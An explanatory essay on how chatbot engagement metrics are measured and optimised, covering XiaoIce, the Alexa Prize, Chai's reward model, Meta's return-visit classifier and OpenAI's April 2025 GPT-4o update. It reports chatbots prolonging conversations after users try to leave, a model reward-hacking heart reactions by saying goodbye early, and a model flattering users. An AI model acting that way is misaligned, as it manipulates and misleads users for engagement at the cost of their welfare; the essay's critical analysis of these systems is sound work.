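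Parents usually consent on behalf of young children, and a child whose classmates have all agreed finds it hard to refuse. In a paired exercise, refusing may also mean a friend misses their turn. The recordings can also remain in use long after the exercise. Nasir and colleagues made their behavioural data public, and transcripts of the children's conversations are available too. This lets other researchers check and reuse the work, but a nine-year-old can hardly foresee who will read what he said.

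Pupils who know that a machine is scoring their attention have a reason to act attentive, which takes effort they could otherwise put into the lesson. Nasir's thesis, *Introducing Productive Engagement for Social Robots Supporting Learning*, opens with students who keep up a good image while playing a video game under the table, and others who always seem distracted but ace their exams. A robot using a detector trained on teachers' impressions would reward the first group and keep prompting the second to pay attention. Nasir and colleagues also quote Whitehill and colleagues' warning that sitting quietly seems to measure compliance more than engagement.

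### The EU rule on emotion inference

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as the face or voice. Its recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, justify the ban partly on the grounds that such systems are unreliable and that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The definition covers emotions such as happiness, excitement, shame and satisfaction, but the recitals exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue. They also exclude detecting an obvious smile or a raised voice, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

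Engagement isn't on the list, so whether the ban covers a detector depends on what its label means. A system that reads enjoyment or frustration from pupils' faces clearly infers emotion. Attention is less clear, but under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, schools may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. They do allow software that tracks where a candidate is looking during an online exam, because it infers no emotion. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's courts have the final say.

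On this reading, a tutoring product in an EU school could not use the facial measures of frustration from the gold-mine study. It probably could use Hermione's score, which counts talk and silence, provided nobody took it as a sign of interest or boredom. The rule concerns what the system infers, so renaming a boredom detector a "participation score" wouldn't help. Nasir's experiments took place in Switzerland, outside the EU, and the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research.

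The recitals give therapeutic use as an example of the medical exception, so a robot for autism therapy may qualify where an ordinary classroom tutor would not. The ban also doesn't cover a tutoring robot that a family buys for use at home. The Act treats emotion recognition in that setting as high-risk, so the company that makes the robot has duties to meet but can still sell one that detects boredom from a child's face.

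## Social chatbots built for longer conversations

A chatbot has to detect boredom from the user's text. Microsoft's XiaoIce, launched in China in May 2014, took replies such as "OK" and "go on" as signs that a user was losing interest, and changed the subject. XiaoIce was a companion chatbot, meaning one with a persistent character and a continuing relationship with the user. On the messaging app WeChat, its character was an 18-year-old girl with a sense of humour. Companionship has no task to complete, so the designers judged XiaoIce by the length of its conversations instead of by task success.

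### XiaoIce and turns per session

Shum, He and Li (2018), in *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, proposed measuring the success of social chatbots by the average number of conversation-turns per session (CPS). They expected a search engine to need one turn, a personal assistant one to three, a travel-planning or customer-service system three to seven, and a social chatbot ten or more. Bing's engineers, also at Microsoft, tracked a similar ratio, queries per session, but usually wanted it to fall.

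*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that XiaoIce's conversations averaged 5 turns at launch, 23 in 2016 and still 23 in July 2018. In the team's own user study, conversations between people averaged 9 turns. Zhou and colleagues present XiaoIce's higher figure as an achievement, but people who stop after nine turns may have said what they wanted to say.

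An invented example of one user's week shows how the metric works. On Monday she chats about a film, on Wednesday she asks for a reminder to ring her sister, and on Friday she talks about work. The reminder takes two turns if the chatbot understands her, and eight if it gets the day wrong and then the name.

| Turns in each session | Chatbot understands | Chatbot misunderstands | Chatbot misunderstands and she skips Friday |
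|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, film | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Wednesday, reminder | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Friday, work | 10 | 10 | none |
| Turns per session | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The misunderstanding raises CPS by a third. If it annoys her so much that she stays away on Friday, CPS is still higher than in the week when everything worked, even though she exchanges 14 turns instead of 18.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot can prolong a conversation by replying "I don't understand, what do you mean?" They argue that this fails in the long run, because few people will keep talking to a chatbot that gives bland replies. They therefore averaged CPS over a long period, typically one to six months, and considered it alongside the number of active users. They expected a useful skill, such as giving a weather report, to shorten the current session but increase conversation in the long run, because people who find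 the chatbot handy may come to trust it.

This is the revealed-preference argument again, and it is stronger for companionship than for search, because people who talk to a friend usually want the conversation itself, while most people search only to get an answer. Shum and colleagues write that users reported a more positive outlook, emotional support and a sense of belonging, though they give no figures. Sixth Tone's *The AI Girlfriend Seducing China's Lonely Men* describes a young disabled man who credits XiaoIce with saving his life when he was close to suicide. Shortening his conversations to make them more efficient would not have helped him.

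But even together, CPS and active users don't measure how often each person comes back. The woman in the invented log counts as an active user that month whether or not she skips Friday. Bing's team had used sessions per user to measure how often people returned. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) likewise describes sessions per user as the long-term signal in information systems and turns per session as the short-term one.

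A long-run average can also rise because less talkative users have left. If half the users average 4 turns per session and the other half 20, and all have equally many sessions, CPS is 12. If the first half quit, CPS rises to 20. The number of active users would show this loss only if new users weren't replacing those who left, and XiaoIce expanded from one country to five between 2014 and 2017. Zhou and colleagues also equate active users with subscribed users, so their total of 660 million may include many people who had stopped talking to XiaoIce.

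The team's tests suggest that CPS and the number of users respond to different features. The software that changed the subject raised CPS in ordinary chat by 0.5 in a month-long A/B test. A module for recognising users' feelings made no significant difference to CPS, but Zhou and colleagues credit it with the growth in users on the social network Weibo from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. That growth wasn't measured by comparing randomly assigned groups, though, and it probably had other causes as well.

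Some of the techniques in the two papers lengthen conversations in ways that users might not choose. In one example, a user asks what time it is, and XiaoIce has the answer but makes conversation before giving it. In another, a user says he is going to bed. XiaoIce tells him to go ahead but mentions its favourite singer, and the chat runs for nine more turns. This is much gentler than the farewell tactics of some later companion apps, and the user is touched by the song XiaoIce sends him, but it still prolongs the chat after he has said he is going to bed.

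Shum and colleagues cite XiaoIce's longest sessions as evidence of its value in people's daily lives. The record in China was 7,151 turns over 29 hours and 33 minutes. Zhou and colleagues list the same record, but they also describe a 30-minute timeout that forces users to take breaks for their health. They worried that people might become addicted to a personality no human could match, or cut themselves off from everyone else. Neither problem shows up in CPS, because a user who has stopped seeing friends may well have longer sessions.

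Zhou and colleagues describe conversation mathematically as a series of decisions with CPS as the reward, but they did not train the whole system to maximise it. Engineers built features, tested them on users, and judged them by CPS, the number of active users and the feedback users gave when asked. Zhou and colleagues left for future work the joint training of the parts with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to increase a score.

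Microsoft announced in July 2020 that it would turn XiaoIce into an independent company, according to Synced's *Microsoft Will Divest XiaoIce as an Independent Business* (2020). By then the chatbot had disappeared from the social app QQ and returned, and Sixth Tone reports that it also disappeared from WeChat after scandals over sexual and political conversations. The developers responded with a large filter that XiaoIce's chief executive, Li Di, said made the chatbot "dumber". Many long-term fans felt betrayed because they had formed the lasting bond the designers wanted, and the change to the software felt like damage to a relationship.

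Chen (2021) reported that XiaoIce had 150 million users in China by August 2021, and that people could use it to build a virtual girlfriend or boyfriend on WeChat. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* that the wider Chinese market shrank abruptly in 2026, when a July rule led ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to withdraw their companion apps.

### The Alexa Prize: twenty minutes and four out of five

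Amazon's Alexa Prize, a yearly university contest launched in 2016, measured both how long conversations lasted and how users rated them. The goal was a chatbot that could talk coherently and engagingly for 20 minutes and earn an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020) describes the procedure. People said "Alexa, let's chat" to an Amazon device and got one of the competing chatbots. They could stop whenever they liked, and Alexa then asked how they felt about speaking with this socialbot again. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) reports that Amazon assigned the chatbots at random and didn't tell users which one they had.

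Because the target requires both a high rating and a long conversation, it should exclude chatbots that keep people talking through constant misunderstandings, as well as those that tell a single good joke. But the rating measures whether people want to return, which is not quite the same as whether they enjoyed the conversation or gained anything from it. A delightful ten-minute chat also fails the target because it is too short.

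Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018), in *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, tested whether longer conversations got higher ratings. They had more than 200,000 conversations with their chatbot, Alana, a 2017 Alexa Prize finalist, and users had rated about half of them. The correlation between length and rating was 0.11, so length accounted for only about 1% of the variation in ratings. Noisy ratings may be part of the reason, since some users gave high marks to conversations that had clearly gone badly.

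Other work from the contest was more favourable to length. In *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020), no simple measure correlated better with ratings than the number of turns, although the author warns that rewarding turns could encourage redundant replies. *Conversational AI* (2018), Amazon's account of the first contest, says that a set of measures including duration and turns correlated strongly with ratings, but it also calls a correlation of 0.352 strong, so these correlations may be modest too.

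These findings can be compatible. The number of turns may be the best of several weak measures, and averaging over thousands of conversations removes much of the noise in single ratings. Amazon found a correlation of 0.93 between the public's ranking of the chatbots and the judges'. Length could therefore help to rank chatbots while indicating very little about whether a particular person enjoyed a particular conversation.

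Shalyminov and colleagues went on to use conversation length for training. Alana generated several candidate replies to each message, and a program called a ranker chose between them. The team trained one ranker on ratings and another on length, then tested how often each chose a reply that a user had praised (with words such as "that's pretty cool") over a random one. With 500,000 training examples each, the ranker trained on ratings chose the praised reply 84.7% of the time and the one trained on length 82.4%. More data was available for length, since only some conversations have ratings, and with up to a million examples the length-trained ranker reached 87%.

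This counts in favour of length, which takes no extra effort to collect and did about as well as asking people. The test was fairly easy, however, because a random reply often has nothing to do with the conversation. The team had also removed the longest 5% of conversations before training because some consisted of users repeating themselves, a problem that someone had to look at the conversations to find.

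*Athena 2.0* (2021), a paper on another contestant, scored topics by multiplying the number of utterances by the conversation's rating. A conversation of 30 utterances rated 2 therefore scores the same as one of 12 utterances rated 5, so length can make up for a low rating. Amazon's target didn't allow this, because a winner had to pass both thresholds.

The semi-finalists remained far from both thresholds. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) reports that the median conversation lasted 128 seconds by the end of the 2018 semi-finals. *Athena 2.0* reports a semi-final median of 2.12 minutes (about 127 seconds) in June 2021, with an average rating of 3.41. Many people had started a chat by accident and left after a turn or two, so these medians understate how long interested users stayed.

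### Chai's engagement reward model

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used the app's logs to choose what its chatbots said. They began with 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot's reply, and labelled that reply according to what the user did next. They tried three main labels:

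- Continuation gives a reply a 1 if the user went on to send at least a set number of further messages, and a 0 otherwise. Requiring two messages worked better than requiring one.
- No retry gives a reply a 1 unless the user pressed the button for a different reply.
- The combined label gives a 1 only if the conversation continued and the user did not ask for a different reply.

The researchers then trained a reward model, a program that scores replies, to predict the chance that a reply would get a 1, given the recent conversation. When a user writes, the chatbot generates four replies, and the app sends the one the reward model scores highest. The chatbot is a version of the open model GPT-J trained further on novels and other literature, and this process does not change it.

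Suppose a user writes that she has an exam tomorrow and ought to sleep. If the reward model gives "Sleep well, good luck!" a 35% chance of getting two more messages, and "Wait, there's something I never told you" an 80% chance, the app sends the second. Nobody at the company needs to have thought of that tactic. Under the continuation label, the last replies before a user leaves count as failures, whatever the reason for leaving. That includes a warm goodbye, which would be a success under Sidner's definition of engagement.

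Chai tested the reward models in two stages. The first compared random groups of users with and without a reward model for at least 12 hours, extending the test if a group had fewer than 20,000 sessions. It measured mean conversation length, the average number of user messages per session, which is CPS under another name. Promising models went on to a 30-day test on new users, with at least 10,000 in each group. In a test of the three labels, the changes relative to having no reward model were as follows:

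| Label | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| No retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in 100 users were still using the chatbot on day 30 without a reward model, a 30% gain would raise that to 13. Conversation length rose more in other tests, by 50.9% with a larger reward model trained on 12 million examples. The largest gain in the results is 54.3%, compared with "up to 70%" in the abstract, and about 17 points of that 54.3% came from switching to a different chatbot.

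The label that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points each, so the gap between the continuation and no-retry labels is probably real but not certain. Fewer disliked replies can't fully explain why people came back, because the continuation label reduced retries just as much. Perhaps some of the replies that kept people talking also made them less keen to return. A developer who used conversation length as a stand-in for retention would have picked the wrong label.

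Conversation length also depends on things other than what the chatbot says. An artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3.0%, and a delay of two seconds shortened them by 6.1%.

Irvine and colleagues did not measure users' welfare. They assume that captivating replies make people talk longer and return more often, and treat both behaviors as direct evidence of quality. A 30% rise in retention could come from a better companion or from a habit that is harder to break. Chai followed tens of thousands of new users for a month and could have asked a sample of them whether they felt less lonely, were sleeping well, or were glad of the time they had spent.

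The company also published anonymised versions of the conversations behind the paper. Other researchers can use them to check the work, but users wrote the messages as if to a friend or a character in a story. Someone who described their job, town and marriage may still be identifiable after their name is removed.

Irvine and colleagues presented the method as a first step and planned to keep retraining both the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations. Meta later trained a classifier on another behavioural label, whether a user returned within six hours.

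### Judging a chatbot and training one

| | XiaoIce | Alexa Prize | Chai |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers counted | Turns per session over months, and active users | Length of conversation and user rating | Messages per session, retries and 30-day retention |
| What they asked users | Feedback on new features | How they felt about talking to the chatbot again | Star ratings for 5% of replies |
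| What the metric did | Judged new features | Judged the contestants, and at least one team also trained on length | Judged versions and trained the model that chose replies |

When a metric is used only to evaluate a system, people still propose the changes. XiaoIce's team released about one new skill a week, and an engineer could refuse to build a feature that seemed manipulative, however well it might score. Chai's reward model selected among draft replies every time a user sent a message, and it could learn tactics that no engineer had proposed or would have approved. Under Goodhart's law, this matters most when the drafts differ more in how well they keep users chatting than in how much they benefit them.

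User ratings are a safeguard only if they can override measures of engagement. Under the Alexa Prize rules, a chatbot with an average rating of 3 could not win, however long its conversations were. Chai also collected star ratings and trained reward models on them, but it judged those models by how much they lengthened conversations, which was 9.8% for the best one.

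## Meta's prediction of who returns within six hours

Chai's reward model chose replies while people were chatting. Meta has used a similar classifier before user testing, when its developers have more versions of an assistant than they can test. An A/B test at Meta takes seven days to show a change in engagement, and can usually settle only a handful of the comparisons that teams want. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) describe an offline score, which developers can compute before any user sees the new version, and check how well it predicts A/B test results. The paper doesn't name the assistant, which is in public use and can call software tools. Engagement here means whether people come back and how much they use the assistant over a week.

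### From a return visit to a prediction

The score begins with a label that Meta can read from its logs:

label = 1 if the user starts a new session within six hours of the old one ending, and 0 otherwise

A user who gets a good recipe at noon and comes back the next day counts as a 0, while one who returns after two hours to complain about a wrong tax figure counts as a 1. The label also depends on the session cutoff, which determines whether a late follow-up question counts as a return. Return time is an old measure. *From Attention to Participation* (2017) traces "absence time", the gap between sessions, to work by Dupret and Lalmas in 2013.

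Meta's team trained a language model to read a conversation and the assistant's latest answer and estimate the probability that the label would be 1. To judge a new version of the assistant, the team has it answer a fixed set of 4,832 cases from logged conversations, and the trained model scores those answers. No user has seen them, so the scores are estimates based on what people did after similar answers.

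To favor cases where the answer matters, the team uses another language model to read each logged conversation to the end. It looks for the point where the next answer could most affect the user's progress and where a weak and a strong assistant would probably differ. Greetings and trivial requests rank low, and the team leaves out conversations with only one question.

A calibration step then turns the scores into a prediction:

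predicted change = d × (w₁ × score difference + w₂ × tier difference + w₃ × z₃ + w₄ × z₄)

The score difference is the new version's average score minus that of the control, the version it would replace. The tier difference records whether the new version uses a model from a higher, lower or equal capability tier. Li and colleagues withhold the weights and don't identify z₃ and z₄, though they mention data on answer length and the amount of formatting in their supplement. The factor d adjusts for the length of the test and equals 1 for a three-day test. The team fitted the weights to past experiments for which they had both offline scores and real results, and then froze the weights.

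Cedar, an invented candidate, is the current assistant with a new system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Cedar's answers average 31.6% on the classifier and the control's average 30.4%, a difference of 1.2 points. If the weight on that difference is 0.5, it contributes +0.6. The tier difference is zero because both versions use the same model. If Cedar's heavier formatting subtracts 0.2 and its longer answers add 0.1, the predicted change is +0.5%.

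The team then checks whether that result depends on a few odd cases. They draw 4,832 cases at random from the original 4,832, allowing repeats, and recompute the result. They do this 10,000 times. If the middle 95% of results is entirely above zero, for example from +0.2 to +0.8, they predict that Cedar will raise engagement. If the range includes zero, they make no prediction.

Meta stored these predictions on a three-day scale and compared them with seven-day results. The comparison therefore tests whether the predictions got the direction of a change and the ranking of candidates right, but not whether a predicted change of +0.5% would turn out to be +0.5%.

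### How often the predictions were right

Li and colleagues compared predictions with results for 489 contrasts from 27 experiments. Each contrast pairs one candidate with its control. The earliest 286 include data that the team used to develop the method. The main test uses 113 contrasts from eight experiments run after the team had frozen the weights.

They summarise accuracy with F1, which combines precision, the share of calls that were correct, with recall, the share of real changes that the score found. A "real change" here is one that the A/B test could distinguish from chance. The calibrated score made 75 calls, the tests found 68 real changes, and 58 calls matched one. Precision was therefore 58/75, or 77.3%, and recall was 58/68, or 85.3%. F1 is

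2 × correct calls / (calls + real changes) = 2 × 58 / (75 + 68) = 81.1%.

The uncalibrated classifier score reached 34.3%. It predicted the wrong direction 31 times, either a rise where engagement fell or a fall where it rose. The calibrated score never predicted the wrong direction, and its 17 incorrect predictions were all cases where the A/B test found no clear change.

These figures deserve somewhat less weight because the 113 contrasts aren't independent. Several candidates in an experiment may share a control. The experiments also supply different numbers of contrasts, and three supply only one each. When every experiment counts equally, F1 is 63.0% for the calibrated score and 16.0% for the raw one. The team computed all the predictions before the tests began, so it couldn't have fitted them to the results, but it chose the method of analysis afterwards.

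The score also did better than five other offline evaluators in use at Meta, a mix of model judges and rule-based checks. On 157 contrasts that all of them had scored, it reached 72.4% and the best of the others reached 46.7%. The comparison is fair if the purpose is to predict engagement, but a judge that rewarded correct answers could do badly in it and still correctly identify the more accurate assistant.

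### When the models came from different tiers

The large gap between the raw and calibrated scores comes mainly from comparisons between models of different tiers.

| Contrasts in the main test | Score | Calls | Real changes | Correct | Wrong direction | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tiers (35) | Raw | 32 | 35 | 1 | 31 | 3.0% |
| Different tiers (35) | Calibrated | 33 | 35 | 33 | 0 | 97.1% |
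| Same tier (78) | Raw | 40 | 33 | 23 | 0 | 63.0% |
| Same tier (78) | Calibrated | 42 | 33 | 25 | 0 | 66.7% |

Li and colleagues first saw this failure in a batch of five experiments between the development data and the main test. The classifier rated 22 candidates clearly above controls from a different tier, and engagement fell for all 22. In the earlier data, 57 of its 64 predictions across tiers were correct, but it got none right among the eight contrasts where it most favoured the candidate. The later experiments contained many more contrasts of that kind.

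This shows where the prediction failed but not why. One possible cause is that the classifier learned from answers by models already in use, so it may misjudge how a model from another tier writes. Another is that it takes only text as input, so it can't account for response time. A larger model may write a better answer but take longer, and delays shortened conversations in Chai's tests. The paper doesn't test either explanation. It also keeps the tiers anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether the 22 candidates were the stronger or the weaker models.

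The correction came from the tier term. When the team removed it from the formula, all 22 errors returned, and the tier term alone got all 22 directions right. The calibrated score therefore improved because it included a pattern from past experiments in how engagement changes when Meta moves between tiers, not because it measured these answers better. If Cedar ran on a model from a different tier and the tier term were −2.0, its prediction would go from +0.5% to −1.5%, even with the same answers. The tier term is useful while the pattern holds, but it could mislead developers about the first model that doesn't fit.

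The classifier does contribute in other settings. On 84 earlier contrasts held out of the fitting, the tier term alone reached an F1 of 48.2%, the classifier alone 63.9%, and the two together 77.7%. The full formula reached 87.3%.

Meta uses the score mainly to choose among system prompts and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training), and most of those comparisons are within one tier. In within-tier comparisons, the calibrated score beat the raw one by only 3.7 points in the main test, and resampling the experiments gave a range from 0 to 11.1. In the batch that exposed the failure, it made 12 within-tier predictions, and the tests confirmed none of them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the case for using the score day to day rests on this moderate agreement, not on the headline figures.

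### What a return is evidence of

Li and colleagues break the question of whether an offline score can be trusted into three parts:

- Does the label, returning within six hours, represent the outcome that the A/B test measures?
- Does the classifier respond to meaningful differences between assistants, including ones unlike those in the logs?
- Do the cases and the calibration preserve the differences that show up among real users?

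The order matters because careful calibration can't fix a label that stands for the wrong thing. The experiments tested the whole chain at once, so they don't show that the label or the classifier is sound on its own. In the tier result, for example, the chain gave the right answer for 22 candidates that the classifier had got wrong.

A fourth question, outside the chain, is whether the seven-day outcome reflects what is good for the user. If it doesn't, predicting it better only helps developers choose the wrong versions faster.

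Measurement researchers would call the 113 contrasts evidence of predictive validity, meaning that a measurement forecasts something it ought to forecast. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat predictive validity as one of seven kinds of evidence about a measurement, and add that people must examine validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context. Meta's score has fairly good predictive validity for engagement on one product. Showing that it also measures welfare would require different evidence, such as whether users finished what they came to do or were glad of the time they spent.

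Li and colleagues write that "engagement is not user welfare", and that the six-hour label can't distinguish users who return because the assistant helped from those who return because it didn't. They also warn that tuning a system towards this label could reward needlessly prolonged interaction.

Returns may still be a better metric than minutes. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a person scrolling through posts or videos as having an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the reflective side decides whether to continue only if the impulsive side doesn't carry on automatically. Sessions can therefore grow longer because the content is worth more time or because the impulsive side is making more of the decisions, and an A/B test of session length can't distinguish these causes. But in this model the reflective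 side decides whether to visit at all, taking into account the time it expects to waste, so a return is better evidence of benefit than a long session.

In *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper from Meta's research lab, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) also prefer return visits but think that impulse can cause them too. In their model, each past session raises the chance of another visit through gratification, whose effect fades quickly, and through usefulness, whose effect lasts. They conclude that developers can estimate usefulness from the timing of visits over the long run. They tested this only on synthetic data, and the model leaves out long-term addiction, which could also keep people returning for months.

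On this view, six hours is a poor window for measuring usefulness. Suppose the effect of gratification halves every two hours and that of usefulness every week, and that a session eventually prompts one return of each kind. Within six hours, 87.5% of the impulsive returns will have happened but only 2.4% of the useful ones. After seven days, half of the useful ones will have happened. A classifier trained on the six-hour label would learn almost entirely from impulsive returns, even if the seven-day outcome were a reasonable guide to usefulness.

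These half-lives are invented, and they may suit a video feed better than an assistant. Someone building a spreadsheet may come back within the hour because the last formula worked and they need the next one. Meta could ask a random sample of people who return within six hours why they came back. The label would deserve more trust if most had a new task, but if many had come back to fix the last answer, as Alder's users had, developers should stop treating a high score as a good sign.

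### Versions and users that the score can miss

All of this evidence comes from versions that reached an A/B test, so it can't show how many good versions the score would have screened out. That matters most at the bottom of the ranking, where the score was less accurate. In the earlier data, the score correctly identified 19 of the 21 versions that performed best in their experiments, but only 15 of the 21 that performed worst. Li and colleagues recommend sending low-ranked versions to human reviewers instead of rejecting them automatically.

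They also worry about groups that the averages hide, because their data isn't divided by language, region or type of user. In *CharacterFlywheel*, from another Meta project, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that their chatbot sometimes answered Hindi speakers in English, and they cut the failure rate from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult set of examples. Suppose a repair like that raised scores by ten points in Hindi conversations, which made up 2% of the cases. The overall average would rise by only 0.2 points, and the repaired version might be passed over for one with a slightly more cheerful prompt.

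People who have given up on a product are even harder to observe. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) gives an example in which 60% of users are satisfied and the unsatisfied are 30 percentage points less likely to come back. A survey of active users would then find 68% satisfied. Meta draws its cases from logged conversations, so few come from people who left early. Excluding single-question conversations also removes people who asked once, got a poor answer and never wrote again, along with people who got exactly what they needed.

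### Whether it stays an instrument

Li and colleagues say that Meta should use the score only to choose which versions to test, and should use A/B tests and human review to decide what to release. This restriction matters because the same sort of label can also be a training objective. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) defines the ideal goal of a recommender system by whether users return and stay active within a set window, and seeks the model that maximises that goal.

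Other teams at Meta have found that training a chatbot to score well on an accurate predictor can make the chatbot worse. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a classifier to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would give an answer a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to win hearts, the classifier's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. The team then used the classifier as a reward signal, a score that a model learns to increase. In the most heavily trained version, the classifier was still right about hearts, which rose by 28%, but helpfulness scores fell by 16%, so hearts had become a worse measure of the chatbot's quality. The share of answers containing "bye" also rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because people often give a heart at the end of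 a chat and the chatbot had learned to say goodbye too soon.

One of the classifiers Nie and colleagues built for Meta's social characters predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They thought it would be too easy to exploit as a direct reward, partly because such classifiers respond to the mood of earlier messages instead of the quality of the latest answer. But they did use it to help choose which answers the next model would learn from.

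Li and colleagues' score isn't used in training in either of these ways, but choosing the option with the highest score is also a form of optimisation. If a team writes 50 system prompts whose scores follow a bell curve, the highest score will be about 2.25 standard deviations above average. Part of that lead will reflect benefit to users, and part will reflect whatever else brings people back within six hours. Choosing once is much weaker optimisation than thousands of training steps, but it becomes stronger if the team writes 50 variations on the winner and chooses again, as people who tune prompts tend to do.

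The A/B test that follows does little to prevent this, because it also measures engagement. A prompt that brings people back by leaving answers half finished could pass both stages. This kind of selection can also favour sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when that makes its answers less accurate. OpenAI discovered this after an update to ChatGPT did well in A/B tests in April 2025. Human review is the only step that might catch such a prompt, and only if the reviewers look for something other than engagement.

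The score is an instrument when a team uses it to pick a few versions for testing and then judges them on other grounds. It becomes a target, whatever its builders intended, when a team uses it repeatedly to tune prompts and engagement also decides the final test. Meta could reduce that risk by scoring versions on finished tasks as well as returns, and by reserving some test slots for versions chosen at random from those it would otherwise reject for low scores. Those tests would also show how many good versions it has been rejecting.

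## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and the daily return rate

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. The update had done well in A/B tests, though some staff who tried it before launch thought something was wrong with it. Engagement in this episode mostly means the number of people who return to ChatGPT each day or week.

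### How OpenAI chose HH

A week after the release, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial by itself. The model generally did well in offline tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's pre-launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against good test results. It decided to release the update based on those results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

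*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, gives more detail about those numbers. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval. Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four unnamed employees said that users in A/B tests preferred the answers from one of these versions, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's account lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure but doesn't mention daily returns, so that claim rests on what these four employees said.

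The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. A member of the team said HH felt off, and the reporters describe HH as too eager to keep conversations going. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy informally but left the word out of its test results. Either way, managers knew that people whose job was to judge the model's manner had doubts about it.

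Users began complaining almost immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI described that version as more balanced. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was a March update called GG, one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained were too sycophantic. The company didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

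The complaints don't prove that the A/B test was wrong about what users liked. They came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, and neither account includes figures on whether the average person stopped liking HH after the launch. Flattery is also easier to spot in public, because someone who is told their idea is brilliant may believe it until they see that thousands of other people were told the same thing.

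### Thumbs as a reward signal

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals. For the April update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that its changes, taken together, weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI hasn't published its formula, but a simplified one with two signals shows how this can happen:

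reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × thumbs score

Suppose a frank answer about the cereal café gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.4 on thumbs, while a flattering answer gets 0.5 and 0.9. The weight on thumbs is w, and the weight on the main score is 1 − w. If w is 0.2, the frank answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If w is 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. The flattering answer wins whenever w is above 0.375, even though the frank answer's lead on the main score hasn't changed.

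OpenAI says thumbs ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is plausible for a broken answer, but people can also press thumbs-down on a correct answer they didn't want to hear. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because it records how someone felt when they read the answer, not how the advice turned out.

The evidence that the thumbs signal contributed is fairly good, because it comes from OpenAI, which would have preferred not to publish it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that when OpenAI's teams looked for the cause, they found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. It is less certain how much the signal contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the signal to see whether the flattery went away. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy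 worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

A thumbs-up rates one answer and doesn't measure whether the user returns. Neither account says that OpenAI used return visits as a reward signal. Chai trained a reward model on whether users kept talking, but the evidence from April 2025 doesn't show that OpenAI trained ChatGPT for engagement in that sense.

### Returns as a reason to launch

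Return visits played a role later, when OpenAI decided which version to release. The company confirms that positive signals from users settled the decision, and the four employees say that those signals included daily returns. OpenAI might have chosen HH without them, since users also preferred its answers. OpenAI's A/B tests also count thumbs ratings, so the test partly measured whether a model trained to get thumbs-up got more of them. Meta had the same problem when it trained a chatbot to get heart reactions. The chatbot got more of them, but its answers became less helpful.

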